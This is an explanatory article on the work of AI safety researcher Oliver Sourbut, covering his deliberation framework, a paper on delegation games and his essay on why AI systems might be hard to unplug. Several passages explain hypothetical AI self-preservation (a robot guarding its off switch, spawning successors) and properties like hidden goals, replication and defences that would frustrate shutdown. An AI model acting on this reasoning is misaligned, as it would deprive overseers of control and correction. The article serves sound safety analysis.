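# Oliver Sourbut: his career and work on AI safety, from Oxford to the Future of Life Foundation

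## From software engineering to alignment research, up to 2022

Oliver (Oly) Sourbut is a British researcher in AI safety, the field that tries to keep AI systems from doing serious harm. He first worked in industry as a data scientist and software engineer. In 2021–22 he was among the first scholars at MATS, a training programme that pairs new AI safety researchers with mentors. In 2022 he started a doctorate at Oxford, where he researched how to oversee AI agents built on language models and how to keep systems of several interacting agents safe. He then worked on loss-of-control risks at the UK government's AI Safety Institute (AISI). He is now at the Future of Life Foundation (FLF), which starts and supports new projects, where he works on AI tools that help people reason. This outline is based on MATS's short biography, *Oliver Sourbut (Oly)*, which gives no dates for his moves to AISI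 and FLF.

Much of his work concerns alignment, which is how closely an AI system's goals match those of the people it should serve. Alignment is difficult partly because goals are hard to state. DeepMind (2020) illustrated this with two examples. King Midas asked that everything he touched turn to gold, and then found that his food did too. A student can earn good homework marks by copying, without learning the material. The company had by then collected around 60 cases of AI systems that similarly met a stated goal but not its purpose.

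Even if the goal is stated well, a trained model may pursue a different one. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger, who became the first MATS mentor, distinguished outer from inner alignment. Outer alignment means matching the loss function, the score that training lowers, to what people want. Inner alignment means matching the objective that the trained model pursues to that loss function. Hubinger calls a trained model that itself does optimisation a "mesa-optimizer". Throughout his 2022 writing, Sourbut considered when a system starts to search and plan on its own account.

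So does instrumental convergence, the thesis that very different goals make the same means useful, such as staying in existence and gaining resources. A guest on the podcast Clearer Thinking explained it with a robot ordered to fetch coffee as fast as possible. If someone reaches for its off switch, the robot stops them, because it cannot fetch coffee once it is off. It needs no will to live to do this, only the ability to compare the two outcomes. The same reasoning applies to almost any other errand, which is why a harmless-sounding goal does not reassure people in this field.

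### An engineer among the first MATS scholars

Little is public about Sourbut's years in industry. In 2022 he wrote on his Effective Altruism Forum profile that he had until recently been a senior data scientist and software engineer while "doing occasional AI alignment research with SERI". The profile does not name his employer.

The Stanford Existential Risks Initiative (SERI) set up MATS, which then stood for ML Alignment Theory Scholars. The programme began in late 2021 with a six-week trial in which Hubinger was the only mentor. At the end, each participant took a piece of alignment research from Hubinger's list and wrote a post explaining and extending it. The organisers expected ten to fifteen posts.

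A larger round with six mentors followed in the summer of 2022. In the announcement, *SERI ML Alignment Theory Scholars Program 2022*, the organisers argued that many capable people stayed out of alignment research because they knew no mentors, had no peers to talk to, or could not take the risk. They also thought that people learned faster by working one to one with a mentor than from a reading list, and that mentors' time was the scarce resource. They therefore preferred turning away a strong applicant to admitting a weak one. Scholars who completed four weeks of part-time reading and a two-week trial project went to Berkeley for eight weeks, with grants totalling $22,000.

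MATS does not specify which round Sourbut joined, but it was more likely the first. He thanked SERI for paying for his research time in posts he published that June, and the summer round did not reach Berkeley until 25 July. The programme has since grown a great deal. According to MATS's *Summer 2026* page, that season has 120 fellows and 100 mentors, and by MATS's count three quarters of its pre-2026 alumni now work in the field.

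### Breaking down goal-directed behaviour

Sourbut (2022) opened a sequence of posts on 16 June with *Breaking Down Goal-Directed Behaviour*, about what people mean when they say that something "wants" an outcome. He argues that people deal mostly with minds like their own, so their vocabulary bundles together features that can occur separately in an ant colony, a chess engine or a corporation. Entomologists and AI researchers each know one class of such systems well, but they seldom exchange findings. He avoids the word "agent" because it carries too many associations, and writes "actor" or "controller" instead. He aims to predict how systems will behave, especially in circumstances where nobody has yet observed them.

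Following work on embedded agency, the sequence takes as a premise that real decision-makers are part of the world they act on. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes standard theories of rational choice as putting the decision-maker outside its world, as if it were larger than its environment and made of different stuff. In the second post, *You Only Get One Shot*, Sourbut draws out one consequence of the premise. His basic unit is the "actor-moment", which has a single opportunity to act and is then in the past. The future that its action produces may or may not contain another actor-moment like it. On this view, updating one's memory is a mild form of self-modification, and self-modification is a special case of engineering a successor.

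Sourbut offers this as an intuition pump, an incomplete picture meant to aid thinking, and he leaves open what counts as an act or how long a moment lasts. One reader objected that the picture fits myopia, meaning indifference to the future, better than embedded agency, then partly withdrew the objection. Sourbut replied that "one shot" was perhaps a poor choice of words, since the phrase already has another meaning in machine learning.

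The definitions came on 27 June. A deliberation, in Sourbut's sense, is a decision process that proposes options, ranks them and acts on the ranking, all within one moment. He gives each step a mathematical type, that is, a statement of what goes in and what comes out:

- Propose: S → Δ{X}. From the current state S, the process generates a collection of candidates X. The Δ means that chance may play a part. The collection must hold at least one candidate.
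- Promote: S → {X} → {V}. Given the state and the candidates, the process attaches a weight V to each. Often V is just a number, though in a committee it may matter who voted which way.
- Act: {X × V} → A. The weighted candidates turn into activity A in the world.

Natural selection involves all three steps. The state is the present population. Mutation supplies the candidates, which are random variations on existing genes. Their weights are their success in surviving and reproducing, and the action is the make-up of the next generation. Suppose that two variants start in equal numbers and leave, on average, three and two surviving offspring each. They then make up 60 and 40 per cent of the next generation. The fitter variant has become more common, but both continue into the next round. Promote and Act are physically the same event here, since reproduction both measures fitness and applies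 the result. Sourbut allows for steps to be fused in this way.

He calls a process "promotive" if it shifts weight among candidates in this way and "optive" if it selects one and carries it out. A parliamentary vote is optive. Even a single indivisible motion presents two proposals, to enact it or not. Members weigh them in debate and choose by vote, and another part of the state carries out the choice. The two kinds of process differ in degree, because choosing one proposal is equivalent to giving every other a weight of zero.

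A reaction is the limiting case with only one proposal, so there is nothing to rank. A thermostat adjusts the heating and a Venus flytrap snaps shut without comparing alternatives. Sourbut also counts gradient descent, the standard method for training neural networks, as a reaction. Each step computes a single direction, the one in which the error falls most steeply, and moves the network's settings that way.

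In the 2022 posts, Sourbut uses "control" to mean repeated deliberation, which occurs when a system's activity leaves its decision procedure essentially intact. A thermostat is still a thermostat after it has acted, so it acts again, whereas rusting iron uses itself up and the process ends. There can also be more than one successor. A gene may give rise to many copies of itself, which Sourbut calls homogeneous recursion. A decision-maker may also create or direct others of a different kind, as when an office delegates, or when a walker's intention to cross a room determines where each foot goes, which in turn determines what the muscles do. The units that deliberate need not match individual bodies. One organism contains many controllers, and a foraging ant colony deliberates as a whole even if no single ant does.

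### Why proposals matter

If deliberation has these parts, a system can be good at one and bad at another. Sourbut thinks that most discussions focus on Promote, or how well a system judges its options, and neglect where the options come from. He names no writers who do this, so the criticism rests on his own impression. But he does argue for the importance of proposals in the fourth post, *Deliberation Everywhere*, where he compares systems that do similar jobs.

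Gradient descent and natural selection can reach much the same results under the right conditions. Natural selection evaluates enormous numbers of variants in parallel, whereas gradient descent evaluates no alternatives and uses far fewer resources. Sourbut's explanation is that its one proposal is very good, because the slope indicates which way to go. Mutation is close to symmetrical noise and mostly produces dead ends. A strong enough Propose can therefore make up for a negligible Promote. The comparison is not quite even, since gradient descent needs a target function whose slope it can estimate, which nature doesn't supply, but that difference rather supports his point that the advantage comes from the quality of the proposal.

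The comparison of climbing plants with moss is cleaner because it holds more things fixed. Both spread up a tree towards the light, in the same two or three dimensions and, according to Sourbut, with similar parameters, yet the climbers are much faster. Moss spreads more or less at random. A tendril is biased upwards, grows towards light, and has an orientation that keeps it from doubling back. Sourbut says in a note that he is less sure whether the climbers also judge their options better. Ant colonies are faster still. An ant can smell food at a distance, which narrows the search before it starts, and laying a scent trail takes far fewer resources than growing a stem. The ants are weaker evidence than the plants because the advantage of scent trails has nothing to do with proposals.

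The comparisons show that the quality of proposals could account for large differences in performance, but they involve no measurement and don't establish how much it actually contributes. There is also a theoretical reason to take the point seriously. The good regulator theorem, an older result in control theory, concerns the best possible regulator of a system and ignores limits on computation. Sourbut observes that to meet that standard, a deliberator would have to be certain of generating the best option at least once and then reliably recognise it. He knows of no theorem that establishes how decision-makers with limited computing power should divide their effort between generating options and judging them.

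Most generative models in 2022 were reactive by Sourbut's definition, because they produced one output without weighing others. A person who runs such a model several times and keeps the best result adds a Promote step from outside the model. Sourbut reckons that a good enough judge can raise quality by a few standard deviations this way, but that returns diminish quickly with more attempts. In the AI systems of the time that did deliberate, designers had mostly built in the structure by hand. He thought it was unclear whether any had learned to deliberate through training, which restates Hubinger's question about mesa-optimizers.

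### Instrumental convergence restated

The coffee robot is a lasting thing with a goal, and it protects itself in order to reach that goal. Sourbut rebuilds the argument without assuming a lasting self, starting from the single actor-moment:

1. A decision-maker is finite. It acts once, with limited computing power, and knows neither all the facts nor everything that follows from the facts it has.
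2. It has a goal that one round of deliberation cannot reliably secure, or that later refinement would serve better.
3. Later decision-makers with similar aims, and with the power to act on them, can supply that further work.
4. Other things equal, then, it does better by taking actions that bring such decision-makers about.

In self-preservation, the next decision-maker is the same system a moment later. In replication, the system makes several copies of itself, and in delegation, it builds or directs something quite different that works toward the same ends. On this account, long-lived organisms, genes that copy themselves and bureaucracies all show versions of one strategy.

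If successors help, better successors help more. A better successor makes sharper proposals, ranks them more accurately, has more computation or acts more effectively. Memory, learning, self-improvement and gathering resources are all ways to get these improvements. All four are usually listed as convergent goals, but Sourbut derives them from the parts of deliberation.

The change of starting point matters in practice. A coffee robot that could send a second robot to the kitchen would have less reason to guard its own off switch, so anyone looking only for machines that try to preserve themselves would miss it.

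The strength of the argument depends on the third premise. A successor is useful to a machine only if it shares the machine's aim, and making a more capable system share one's aims is the alignment problem, which the machine would then face itself. Sourbut remarks in a note that the conclusion may be less of a tautology than it looks if there are insuperable obstacles to reliable delegation. A machine facing such obstacles might gain little from building something cleverer than itself. The second premise also excludes goals that a single act can settle. "Other things equal" is a large qualification too, because Sourbut does not try to estimate how strong the incentive is or to show that any particular system would discover it. He claims only that a system able to reason roughly as a human does could grasp it in principle.

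### Objections and a rival definition

Sourbut calls the analysis speculative and grants that to some extent it feels vacuous. Since a reaction counts as a deliberation with one proposal, nearly everything qualifies as a deliberator, even a rock, which always proposes doing what a rock does. He argues that the definition is still useful because it separates systems that generate alternatives from those that do not. For the second group, an investigator can then ask what produced the reaction, what longer deliberation it stands in for, and whether several reactions could combine into a proper deliberator.

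A harder problem than the rock is that the sorting depends on where one draws the boundary. A step of gradient descent is a reaction, but by Sourbut's account the training run around it is weakly deliberative, since every step involves a choice between "step again" and "stop". He also wonders whether ordinary chemical reactions contain tiny deliberations that add up to something smooth. He addresses the general worry in *Deliberation Everywhere*, where he accepts that assigning an algorithm to a physical system involves some arbitrary choices. He argues that finite minds cannot reason without abstractions, and that a good abstraction predicts well over a useful range of conditions. If an ant colony were moved to another garden, a description of its foraging algorithm would still predict what happens when you put food in a given spot, though neither the algorithm nor the concept "ant" would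 describe anything on the surface of the sun.

This is a reasonable standard, and the sequence does not yet meet it. Its examples mostly explain facts that were already familiar. Sourbut has some confidence in the concepts because he applied them to systems he had not used in forming them, which he compares to testing a model on fresh data, but he both devised the concepts and judged the results. He also acknowledges that he knows some of the cases better than others, since he is a professional in machine learning, an amateur in biology, and has only a rough knowledge of markets and parliaments. He writes that the real test is whether other people can use the ideas or find fault with them.

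In the only comment under the opening post, Richard Kennaway instead defined goal-directed behaviour by what a system does. Under his definition, an entity observes the world and varies its actions as needed to steer those observations towards certain values, which are its goal. The definition is short, and it identifies the goal, which Sourbut gives little attention. An outsider can also test it by disturbing the system and watching whether it compensates. But it puts a thermostat and a chess engine in the same class. Sourbut wants to tell them apart because two systems that behave alike in familiar surroundings may behave differently in new ones if they reach their decisions differently. For anyone worried about how an AI system will act outside its training, that is a good reason to prefer his more cumbersome scheme, provided that someone can look inside the system and find the steps he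 describes.

He had also planned posts on where deliberation comes from and on more sophisticated deliberators, including animals, people and some AI systems, but *Breaking Down Goal-Directed Behaviour* ends after four posts, without them. In an undated comment on the Effective Altruism Forum, Sourbut says that thinking about the foundations of agency often brings him "queasily close" to ideas that might also make AI more capable, and that he had kept several of them to himself for over a year. He does not say whether these included ideas for the missing posts.

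## Doctoral research at Oxford on machines that act for several people

In 2022 Sourbut joined AIMS, Oxford's doctoral training centre in Autonomous Intelligent Machines and Systems. According to AIMS CDT's *Our Students*, he designed forecasting, optimisation and control algorithms for real-time bidding at The Trade Desk, an advertising technology company that his forum profile didn't name. In real-time bidding, software buys advertising space for clients in very fast auctions, competing with software buying for other clients. At Oxford he studied the general case, in which several machines act for several people and affect one another's results.

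AIMS students take taught courses, then do short projects with different supervisors before settling on a topic. According to AIMS CDT's *Annual Review 2021/22*, the teaching covers machine learning, robotics and vision, networks of physical devices such as sensors, and control and verification. The *Annual Review 2022/23* lists game theory, reinforcement learning, and the safety and governance of autonomous systems among the modules of Sourbut's first year, along with a course on cooperative AI that was not on the previous year's list.

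Sourbut belonged to the computer science department and to Hertford College, which he represented on the television quiz *University Challenge*. AIMS and the philanthropic Good Ventures Foundation supported him. AIMS CDT lists him with the 2022 intake and MATS describes his Oxford research in the past tense, but neither says whether he completed the doctorate, and no end date is public.

In their multi-agent safety paper *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (2024), Sourbut, Lewis Hammond and Harriet Wood asked what it takes for people to do well when they hand decisions to machines that must then deal with each other. Hammond conceived the initial direction and all three developed it. Sourbut devised and proved most of the bounds, Hammond produced most of the results on inference, and Wood contributed to early experiments. AIMS CDT's *Annual Review 2023/2024* lists the paper, under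 a slightly different title, in the main track of IJCAI 2024, a large AI conference held in Jeju, South Korea.

### Two cars and two passengers

Economists call the party that delegates a task the principal, and the party that acts on its behalf the agent. Their models usually have one of each. A delegation game has several principals, each with one agent. Only the agents act, and their combined choices determine everyone's payoffs. Formally, the game is a triple (S, u, û), where S is the set of all combinations of choices the agents could make, u gives the agents' payoffs and û gives the principals'.

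In the paper's example, two self-driving cars each choose between route A, the autobahn, and route B, along the beachfront. A car receives 6 for A and 2 for B. If both choose the same route they cause congestion, which costs each of them 3 on A or 2 on B. The passengers have payoffs of their own:

| First car, second car | Cars' payoffs | Cars' average | Passengers' payoffs | Passengers' average |
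|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, A | 3, 3 | 3 | 2, 3 | 2.5 |
| A, B | 6, 2 | 4 | 3, 3 | 3 |
| B, A | 2, 6 | 4 | 4, 6 | 5 |
| B, B | 0, 0 | 0 | 3, 0 | 1.5 |

Each car does better on A, whatever the other does. It gets 3 instead of 2 if the other is on A, and 6 instead of 0 if the other is on B. Both therefore take A and average 3. This is the game's only Nash equilibrium, an outcome in which no player can gain by changing its own choice alone. If they split up, they would average 4, the highest average possible, which the authors call the maximal welfare. The ideal welfare is 6, the average if each car could have its favourite outcome at once, which is impossible because only one car can have the autobahn to itself.

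The passengers have no such conflict. If the first car takes the beachfront and the second the autobahn, both passengers get the highest payoff open to them and average 5. The equilibrium gives them half of that. One cause is a failure of control, because the first car prefers a road that its passenger does not. Another is a failure of cooperation, because the cars get in each other's way. (Control here means that an agent acts as its principal wants. In his 2022 posts Sourbut had used the word for repeated deliberation, which is a different idea.)

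### The four measures

Either failure can come from unsuitable preferences or a lack of competence, so the paper defines four measures, each on a scale from 0 to 1.

Individual alignment compares an agent's preferences with those of its principal. The raw payoffs won't do for this, because doubling every payoff or adding ten to it changes the numbers and leaves the preferences as they were. The authors therefore subtract a central value from each player's payoffs and divide by m, a measure of how large the remaining payoffs are. If v and v̂ are the rescaled payoffs of agent and principal, and the bars denote the distance between them, then

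IA = 1 − ½‖v̂ − v‖.

Identical preferences score 1 and opposite preferences score 0. For the cars, the central value is always 3, and m is the largest payoff, ignoring its sign, that remains after subtracting 3. In the table's order, the first car's payoffs become 0, 1, −1/3 and −1, and its passenger's become −1, 0, 1 and 0. The widest gap is 4/3, so this pair scores 1/3. The second car and its passenger score 5/6. Using the widest gap as the distance keeps the arithmetic simple, but it also gives a score of 0 to some preferences that are not exact opposites. The experiments used ordinary straight-line distance, which avoids this problem.

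Individual capability (IC) is how well an agent pursues its own preferences, whatever they are. Given what the others do, an agent scores 0 if it gets the worst payoff available to it, 1 if it gets the best, and proportionally in between. In this game, A is always the better road for a car acting alone, so a car's score is the probability that it picks A. A shortfall counts the same whether it comes from bad planning or random error.

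Collective alignment compares each agent with an imaginary one that cares only about the welfare of the whole group. With μ as the rescaled payoffs of that imaginary agent,

CA = 1 − Σ (mᵢ / Σmⱼ) ‖μ − vᵢ‖.

The fraction gives more weight to agents with stronger preferences. For the two cars, μ is 0, 1/3, 1/3 and −1 over the four outcomes, and each car's preferences are 2/3 away from it, so collective alignment is 1/3. Both cars rank crowding onto the beachfront as the worst outcome, but each prefers to be the one that gets the autobahn.

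Collective capability (CC) is how much of the welfare lost through self-interest the agents manage to recover. For fully competent cars the scale starts at 3, the equilibrium, and ends at 4, the maximum. Suppose that the first car always takes A and the second gives way half the time. They then average 3.5, which is half of the possible improvement, and their collective capability is 0.5. In general the agents achieve a welfare of at least

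wₑ + CC × (wₘₐₓ − w₀),

where wₘₐₓ is the maximal welfare, w₀ is the welfare of the worst equilibrium between perfectly competent agents, and wₑ is the same for agents with their actual failings. The authors adapted this from the price of anarchy, an established measure of what selfish play costs a group.

The second car is not making its best reply when it gives way, so individual capability must mean how well it would play on its own. The formal definition doesn't spell this out, though the method for estimating the measures requires separate observations of agents acting alone and together. The measure of collective capability also doesn't account for how agents cooperate. They might use communication, binding commitments, norms or institutions, and equal results get equal scores. This makes it possible to compare very different systems, but it doesn't show which of them to build, a practical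 question closer to Sourbut's later work on tools for coordination.

The four measures are provably independent, meaning that every combination of their values occurs in some game. A developer therefore cannot rely on improving one measure to improve the others.

### Why perfect control is not enough

Sourbut and colleagues prove that principals can do very badly even when every agent shares its principal's preferences exactly and always makes its best reply. They use the prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two players gains by defecting whatever the other does, although both do better if neither defects than if both do. Faithful agents defect because defecting is better for their own principals. With suitable payoffs, the resulting loss can be arbitrarily close to the full difference between the ideal and the worst welfare. A developer who tested each agent with its own user would find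 nothing wrong with either agent.

A second proof, based on the traveller's dilemma, shows that even people who want nearly the same things can do badly if they have no way to act together. In the usual version of that game, two travellers separately name a value for identical lost luggage. The airline pays both the lower figure, with a small bonus for whoever named it and a small penalty for the other. Each does better by going one step below the other, so the only equilibrium is for both to claim the lowest permitted value. As the number of steps grows, the bonus becomes tiny relative to the sums at stake, and the travellers' preferences become almost identical. Their loss therefore approaches the whole range of permitted claims even as their collective alignment approaches 1.

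Agents that cooperate perfectly can also fail to maximise their principals' combined payoff, because they maximise their own, which may weigh the parties differently. The first passenger's payoffs span only 2 points, from 2 to 4, while those of their car span 6. The car therefore gives a mild preference as much weight as the second car gives a strong one. If all agents are perfectly aligned and capable, the outcome is Pareto-optimal for the principals, meaning that none of them could do better without another doing worse. It is guaranteed to give them the highest total only if the ratio between a principal's strength of preference and its agent's, r = m̂/m, is the same for every principal-agent pair. For the two cars, the ratios are 1/3 and 1.

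Sourbut and his coauthors show that for any shortfall in competence, however slight, there is a game in which perfectly competent agents reach the ideal welfare, but agents that fall short by that amount may settle on an outcome close to the worst. In many other games such shortfalls do less harm, and for those they give a limit on how much welfare can be lost.

### How much the principals can lose

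The paper's main theorem puts these sources of loss into one inequality. On the left is the principals' regret, the difference between the best average welfare that they could have had and what they get:

ŵₘₐₓ − ŵ ≤ (4K/n) Σ m̂ᵢ(1 − IAᵢ) + r[(w₀ − wₑ) + (1 − CC)(wₘₐₓ − w₀)] + R

Hats mark the principals' quantities, and n is the number of principals. The first term on the right is the loss from differences between the agents' preferences and their principals'. These differences count for more when a principal's preferences are strong. The square brackets contain the welfare the agents lose through individual incompetence, followed by the welfare they fail to recover by cooperating. K is a constant that depends on how distance is measured. The factor r converts the agents' losses into the principals' units and lies between the smallest and largest of the pairs' ratios. The remainder R accounts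 for unequal ratios. With a suitable r, it is zero if the ratios are all equal or collective alignment is perfect.

Collective alignment (CA) limits the gap between the ideal and the maximal welfare to (K Σmᵢ/n)(1 − CA). The same formula applies to the principals. If these people want incompatible things, no improvement in their machines will give all of them their first choice.

When both cars take the autobahn, misalignment contributes about 2.33 to the right-hand side, and the cooperation term and remainder together add 1.33, so the theorem allows a loss of up to 3.67. The passengers actually lose 2.5, which satisfies the inequality. But they can't lose more than 3.5 in any outcome, so the theorem doesn't exclude any outcome of this game. It becomes informative when the scores are high, but there is also least to worry about in those cases.

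The same level of cooperation can also produce quite different outcomes for the passengers. When two cars average 3.5, their passengers average between 2.75 and about 4.56, depending mainly on which car gives way.

Sourbut and colleagues conclude that solving all four problems is in general necessary and sufficient for good outcomes. Sufficiency follows from the theorem, since every term on the right is zero when all four scores are perfect. "Necessary" is too strong if taken literally, because an upper limit on losses doesn't prove that a low score must do harm. Badly aligned cars that happened to split up the right way would still give both passengers what they want. The two dilemmas support the more modest conclusion that perfect control guarantees very little without cooperation, which is still enough to worry anyone who tests AI systems one at a time.

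### Tests on random games

Because worst cases may be rare, Sourbut and his co-authors also generated games at random. They varied one measure at a time, held the others at 0.9, and created 25 games with about ten outcomes each at every step. For each game, they found the pure strategies (definite choices with no randomising) that fitted the agents' scores, and averaged the principals' welfare across them.

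The principals' welfare rose with each of the four measures. Alignment mattered more than capability, which Sourbut and his co-authors attribute to the ease of coordinating in such small games. Low collective alignment capped the principals' welfare even when conditions were otherwise favourable. Further runs used games with up to about a thousand outcomes and held the other measures at values from 0 to 1. The general pattern held, but the theoretical limits were looser in larger games and at lower scores. They also simulated 100,000 games to examine the ratios between principals' and agents' strengths of preference. When the ratios were unequal, principals could lose welfare even though their agents were perfectly aligned and lost none themselves.

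The program drew payoffs at random, adjusted them to reach the required alignment scores, and then selected outcomes that matched the capability scores. No AI system played the games. This is a fair test of how the mathematics behaves on typical random payoffs, but road traffic and negotiations have far more structure, and the greater importance of alignment may not carry over to them.

Applying the measures to real systems would require estimating them from behaviour. Sourbut and his co-authors tried this on 100 random games, ranging from ten to 10,000 outcomes, and found alignment much easier to estimate than capability. Alignment can be judged by comparing the payoffs of agent and principal in the outcomes observed. Judging capability requires knowing how much better or worse the agents could have done, and agents of fixed ability may never reveal those alternatives. The comparison somewhat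 favours alignment, however, because every observation included the exact payoffs of all agents and principals, and finding out those payoffs is a large part of the difficulty with real people and machines.

Sourbut and his co-authors could offer only upper limits on capability, and these can be very loose. Their limit on collective capability is the lowest welfare observed when the agents act together, divided by the highest. Suppose two competent cars have no collective capability and are observed in every outcome that the definition allows them. Their average payoff ranges from 3 to 4, which gives a limit of 0.75 when the true score is 0. If every payoff were 100 higher, the limit would rise to 0.99, although the cars would be cooperating no better than before. The researchers acknowledge that practical use will require better methods of inference.

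They restricted the experiments to pure strategies because no existing method could find every mixed equilibrium, in which players randomise, at the necessary scale. The model also pairs each principal with exactly one agent, so it leaves out a company whose single AI system serves millions of customers, and a person who employs several systems at once. The principals hand over the decision completely and cannot correct an agent, replace it or switch it off.

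## Advising government and working at the UK AI Safety Institute

The delegation paper leaves out the possibility of switching an agent off, but Sourbut had already written about it. While he was a doctoral student, the UK's Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office invited him to discuss the opportunities and risks of AI. In a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum, Sourbut says the ministry approached him as a technical expert with a perspective on existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival or long-term prospects. One of the officials' main questions was "If it gets too dangerous, can we just unplug it?"

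A few weeks later he published the substance of his answer in an essay, *Can’t we just unplug it?* He remembers the officials as open-minded and says they filled some gaps in the argument themselves. The essay is undated but probably appeared between March and September 2023. A reader's comment under it mentions GPT-4, which OpenAI released that March, and the essay predates everything on a list of Sourbut's posts that goes back to 20 September.

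### Why the essay leaves out motives

AI safety researchers often answer the officials' question with instrumental convergence, the reasoning behind the coffee robot that protects its off switch. This was also Sourbut's first thought, and he thinks the argument explains part of the problem well. But whether a system has a reason to resist is a separate question from what makes it hard to stop, and he was glad the conversation had focused on the second.

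The approach suits officials because it requires no beliefs about what goes on inside a machine. Floods and weeds are hard to stop, though nobody thinks they want to survive. Sourbut uses "un-unpluggability" for the properties that make a system hard to shut down, and he asked readers to suggest a better word. He describes six properties and says none of the ideas is especially new. Each is a matter of degree, and enough of any one can make a system very hard to shut down.

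### The six properties

The first is rapidity. A flash flood can arrive before people who could stop it have time to act. Speed matters only relative to the speed of the response, so a pandemic can count as rapid if governments are slow. The usual worry about AI is a feedback loop in which AI systems help to improve AI at a pace nobody can predict. Sourbut adds that ordinary engineering had produced decades of exponential growth in computing power without such a loop. He sees no real remedy except to anticipate the danger and build cautiously, which better institutions might make easier. He says faster ways to shut down servers or data centres would be "a minor palliative".

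Imperceptibility can apply to a system's power or to its harmful ends. If people don't notice its power growing, they lose time to respond. Harmful ends can stay hidden even when power is visible, as in a coup by a trusted general. Everyone knows he commands an army, but no one sees a reason to remove him until it is too late. Sourbut recommends researching how trained networks work internally and limiting high-impact uses to systems that people can explain. He argues that without that understanding, watching a system's behaviour cannot provide general guarantees, because a system that has behaved well in every test may behave differently in an untested situation. Even a good understanding of each component would not explain the effects of many systems interacting, the subject of his doctoral work.

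Sourbut could draw on his years as an engineer when considering robustness. Software engineers try to eliminate any single point of failure, and some explicitly plan for someone pulling out the power supply. He recalls both making and receiving the phone call when a critical component fails and the only expert is asleep or on holiday. The same good practice makes a system harder to stop on purpose. An ant colony survives the loss of any one ant, so anyone who wants to get rid of it has to find and deal with every part that matters. Sourbut admits that it is unclear what would help. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) describes the same difficulty. A company can turn off individual servers, but very capable systems run across many machines and can't be stopped by unplugging any one of them. Companies are therefore trying out layers of defences that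 detect suspicious behaviour, stop agents and cut off their resources.

People call a large bank too big to fail when too much else depends on it. Closing it would damage other things of value, which makes closure less attractive and gives the owners of those things a reason to oppose it. Sourbut's most extreme example is oxygen. When early photosynthesis released it into the atmosphere, it killed off most existing life, and now most living things would die without it. He suggests avoiding reliance on capable but unproven AI systems, or planning how to limit the damage if a dangerous one has to be shut down. He also asks who "we" refers to in the officials' question. People who would lose from a shutdown may disagree with those it would make safer, and he points to the difficulty of giving up fossil fuels even though the risks are fairly clear. He acknowledges that the essay does not develop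 this point very far.

A system may also have defences. A large company facing closure can turn to lawyers and publicists, which may deter anyone from trying to close it. For AI, Sourbut considers persuasion, legal protection, cyber capabilities and weapons. He remarks that an AI system would not need to acquire weapons if a government had already given it control of them. He finds no obvious technical remedy and mainly proposes public policies: better security in organisations that hold weapons, smaller stockpiles, earlier detection of new diseases, and rules against machines impersonating people.

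The last property is expansionism, which covers copying, spreading and growth. Sourbut gives it special mention because exponential growth tends to be imperceptible at first and then rapid, as with an invasive weed, and because having many copies makes a system robust. Software is easy to copy, and people will often do the copying themselves. The main remedy is to remove or protect whatever the system needs to grow. In practice, people often wait for a wildfire to burn itself out or learn to live with an established weed. He thinks licensing and monitoring computing power might help, but would probably come too late if a system is already spreading on its own.

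The properties interfere with different stages of a shutdown. Rapidity and imperceptibility keep people from realising in time that they should act. Dependence keeps them from agreeing to act, and robustness and defence hinder them once they try. The officials' question was harder than it sounded because a better off switch helps only at the final stage.

The analogies are less useful for judging how likely any of this is, because Sourbut picked examples that are hard to stop. A list of banks, companies and weeds that people did get rid of would also be long. He argues only that AI systems could plausibly acquire each property, and concludes that the most reliable protection is to avoid building systems that people cannot unplug. This advice is easier to follow for a property that engineers design in, such as robustness, than for dependence, which may develop years after a product's release.

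### Capabilities or relations?

One reader thought a demonstration might persuade people better than an argument. The reader suggested giving GPT-4 a goal and a safety mechanism in a simple text-based world to see whether it would reason its way past the mechanism. Sourbut agreed that such demonstrations are useful but thought they concerned a system's abilities and motives, which he had set aside. The reader objected that a plug is just another safety feature. On that view, un-unpluggability is one more case of capabilities generalising further than safety, meaning that a system's skills carry over to new situations but its safeguards do not.

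Sourbut accepted this for some kinds of defence and for many routes to replication. He rejected it for dependence, robustness and the imperceptibility of harmful ends, because people can bring these about, deliberately or by accident, without any effort by the system. He described all six as "systemic properties which one thing has in relation to its context", where the context is society.

His reply is convincing, at least for dependence. A program that anyone could switch off in a laboratory may be almost impossible to withdraw once hospitals rely on it, even if its code is unchanged. A safety test of the program alone would give the same result in both places. To find out whether people could still turn the program off, a government would also have to look at who uses it and what they would do without it.

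The distinction also affects when Sourbut expects each property to appear. Developers have good commercial reasons to make their products robust, and roughly similar reasons to pursue rapid gains and customers' dependence, as long as they compete for market share. They have more mixed reasons to build systems that conceal, defend or spread themselves. A system might have its own reasons to develop those properties, but Sourbut thought this more likely once AI has broad, human-like abilities (artificial general intelligence, or AGI) and understands its own situation. Until then, mistakes, malice or the obscurity of trained networks could still produce them. In another undated forum comment, Sourbut wrote that OpenAI seemed to be acting as if it were in an unavoidable race to AGI. He asked how many of its staff believed this and what would change their minds.

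### Dependence as the first obstacle

Sourbut expected dependence to cause the earliest problems, and thought emotional attachment might matter as much as economic need. People might resist shutting down a system because they were fond of it or worried about its welfare. His best guess was that such worry would be misplaced for the AI of the time and the near future, though he added that "nobody knows". He therefore saw large risks in letting people regard AI systems as pets, friends or partners, whether or not the systems were dangerous.

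A commenter took the idea further and predicted that society would come to rely on many narrow AI systems until shutting them down became unthinkable, even if everyone professed to accept a 1 per cent chance of extinction. An AGI would then emerge within one of those systems and inherit the infrastructure. Sourbut found this plausible but did not want to rule out other routes, such as attachment to harmless AI carrying over to later, dangerous systems and preventing people from cooperating to restrain them. This possibility is more troubling than the commenter's because the harmless product could pass every safety test and still make the dangerous one harder to stop.

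Chatbot use has grown enormously since he wrote, although wide use does not necessarily mean dependence. The layered defences Axios describes may help a company stop its own systems, but they would not make customers more willing to lose a product they relied on.

### At the AI Safety Institute

Sourbut later joined the government himself, working at the UK AI Safety Institute, a research organisation within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) that became the AI Security Institute in 2025. DSIT's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), which ministers presented to Parliament that November, called the release of ChatGPT "a Sputnik moment for humanity". The institute says it tests leading AI systems before and after their release, advises policymakers in Britain and allied countries, and funds outside research. It has £66 million a year and more than 100 technical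 staff.

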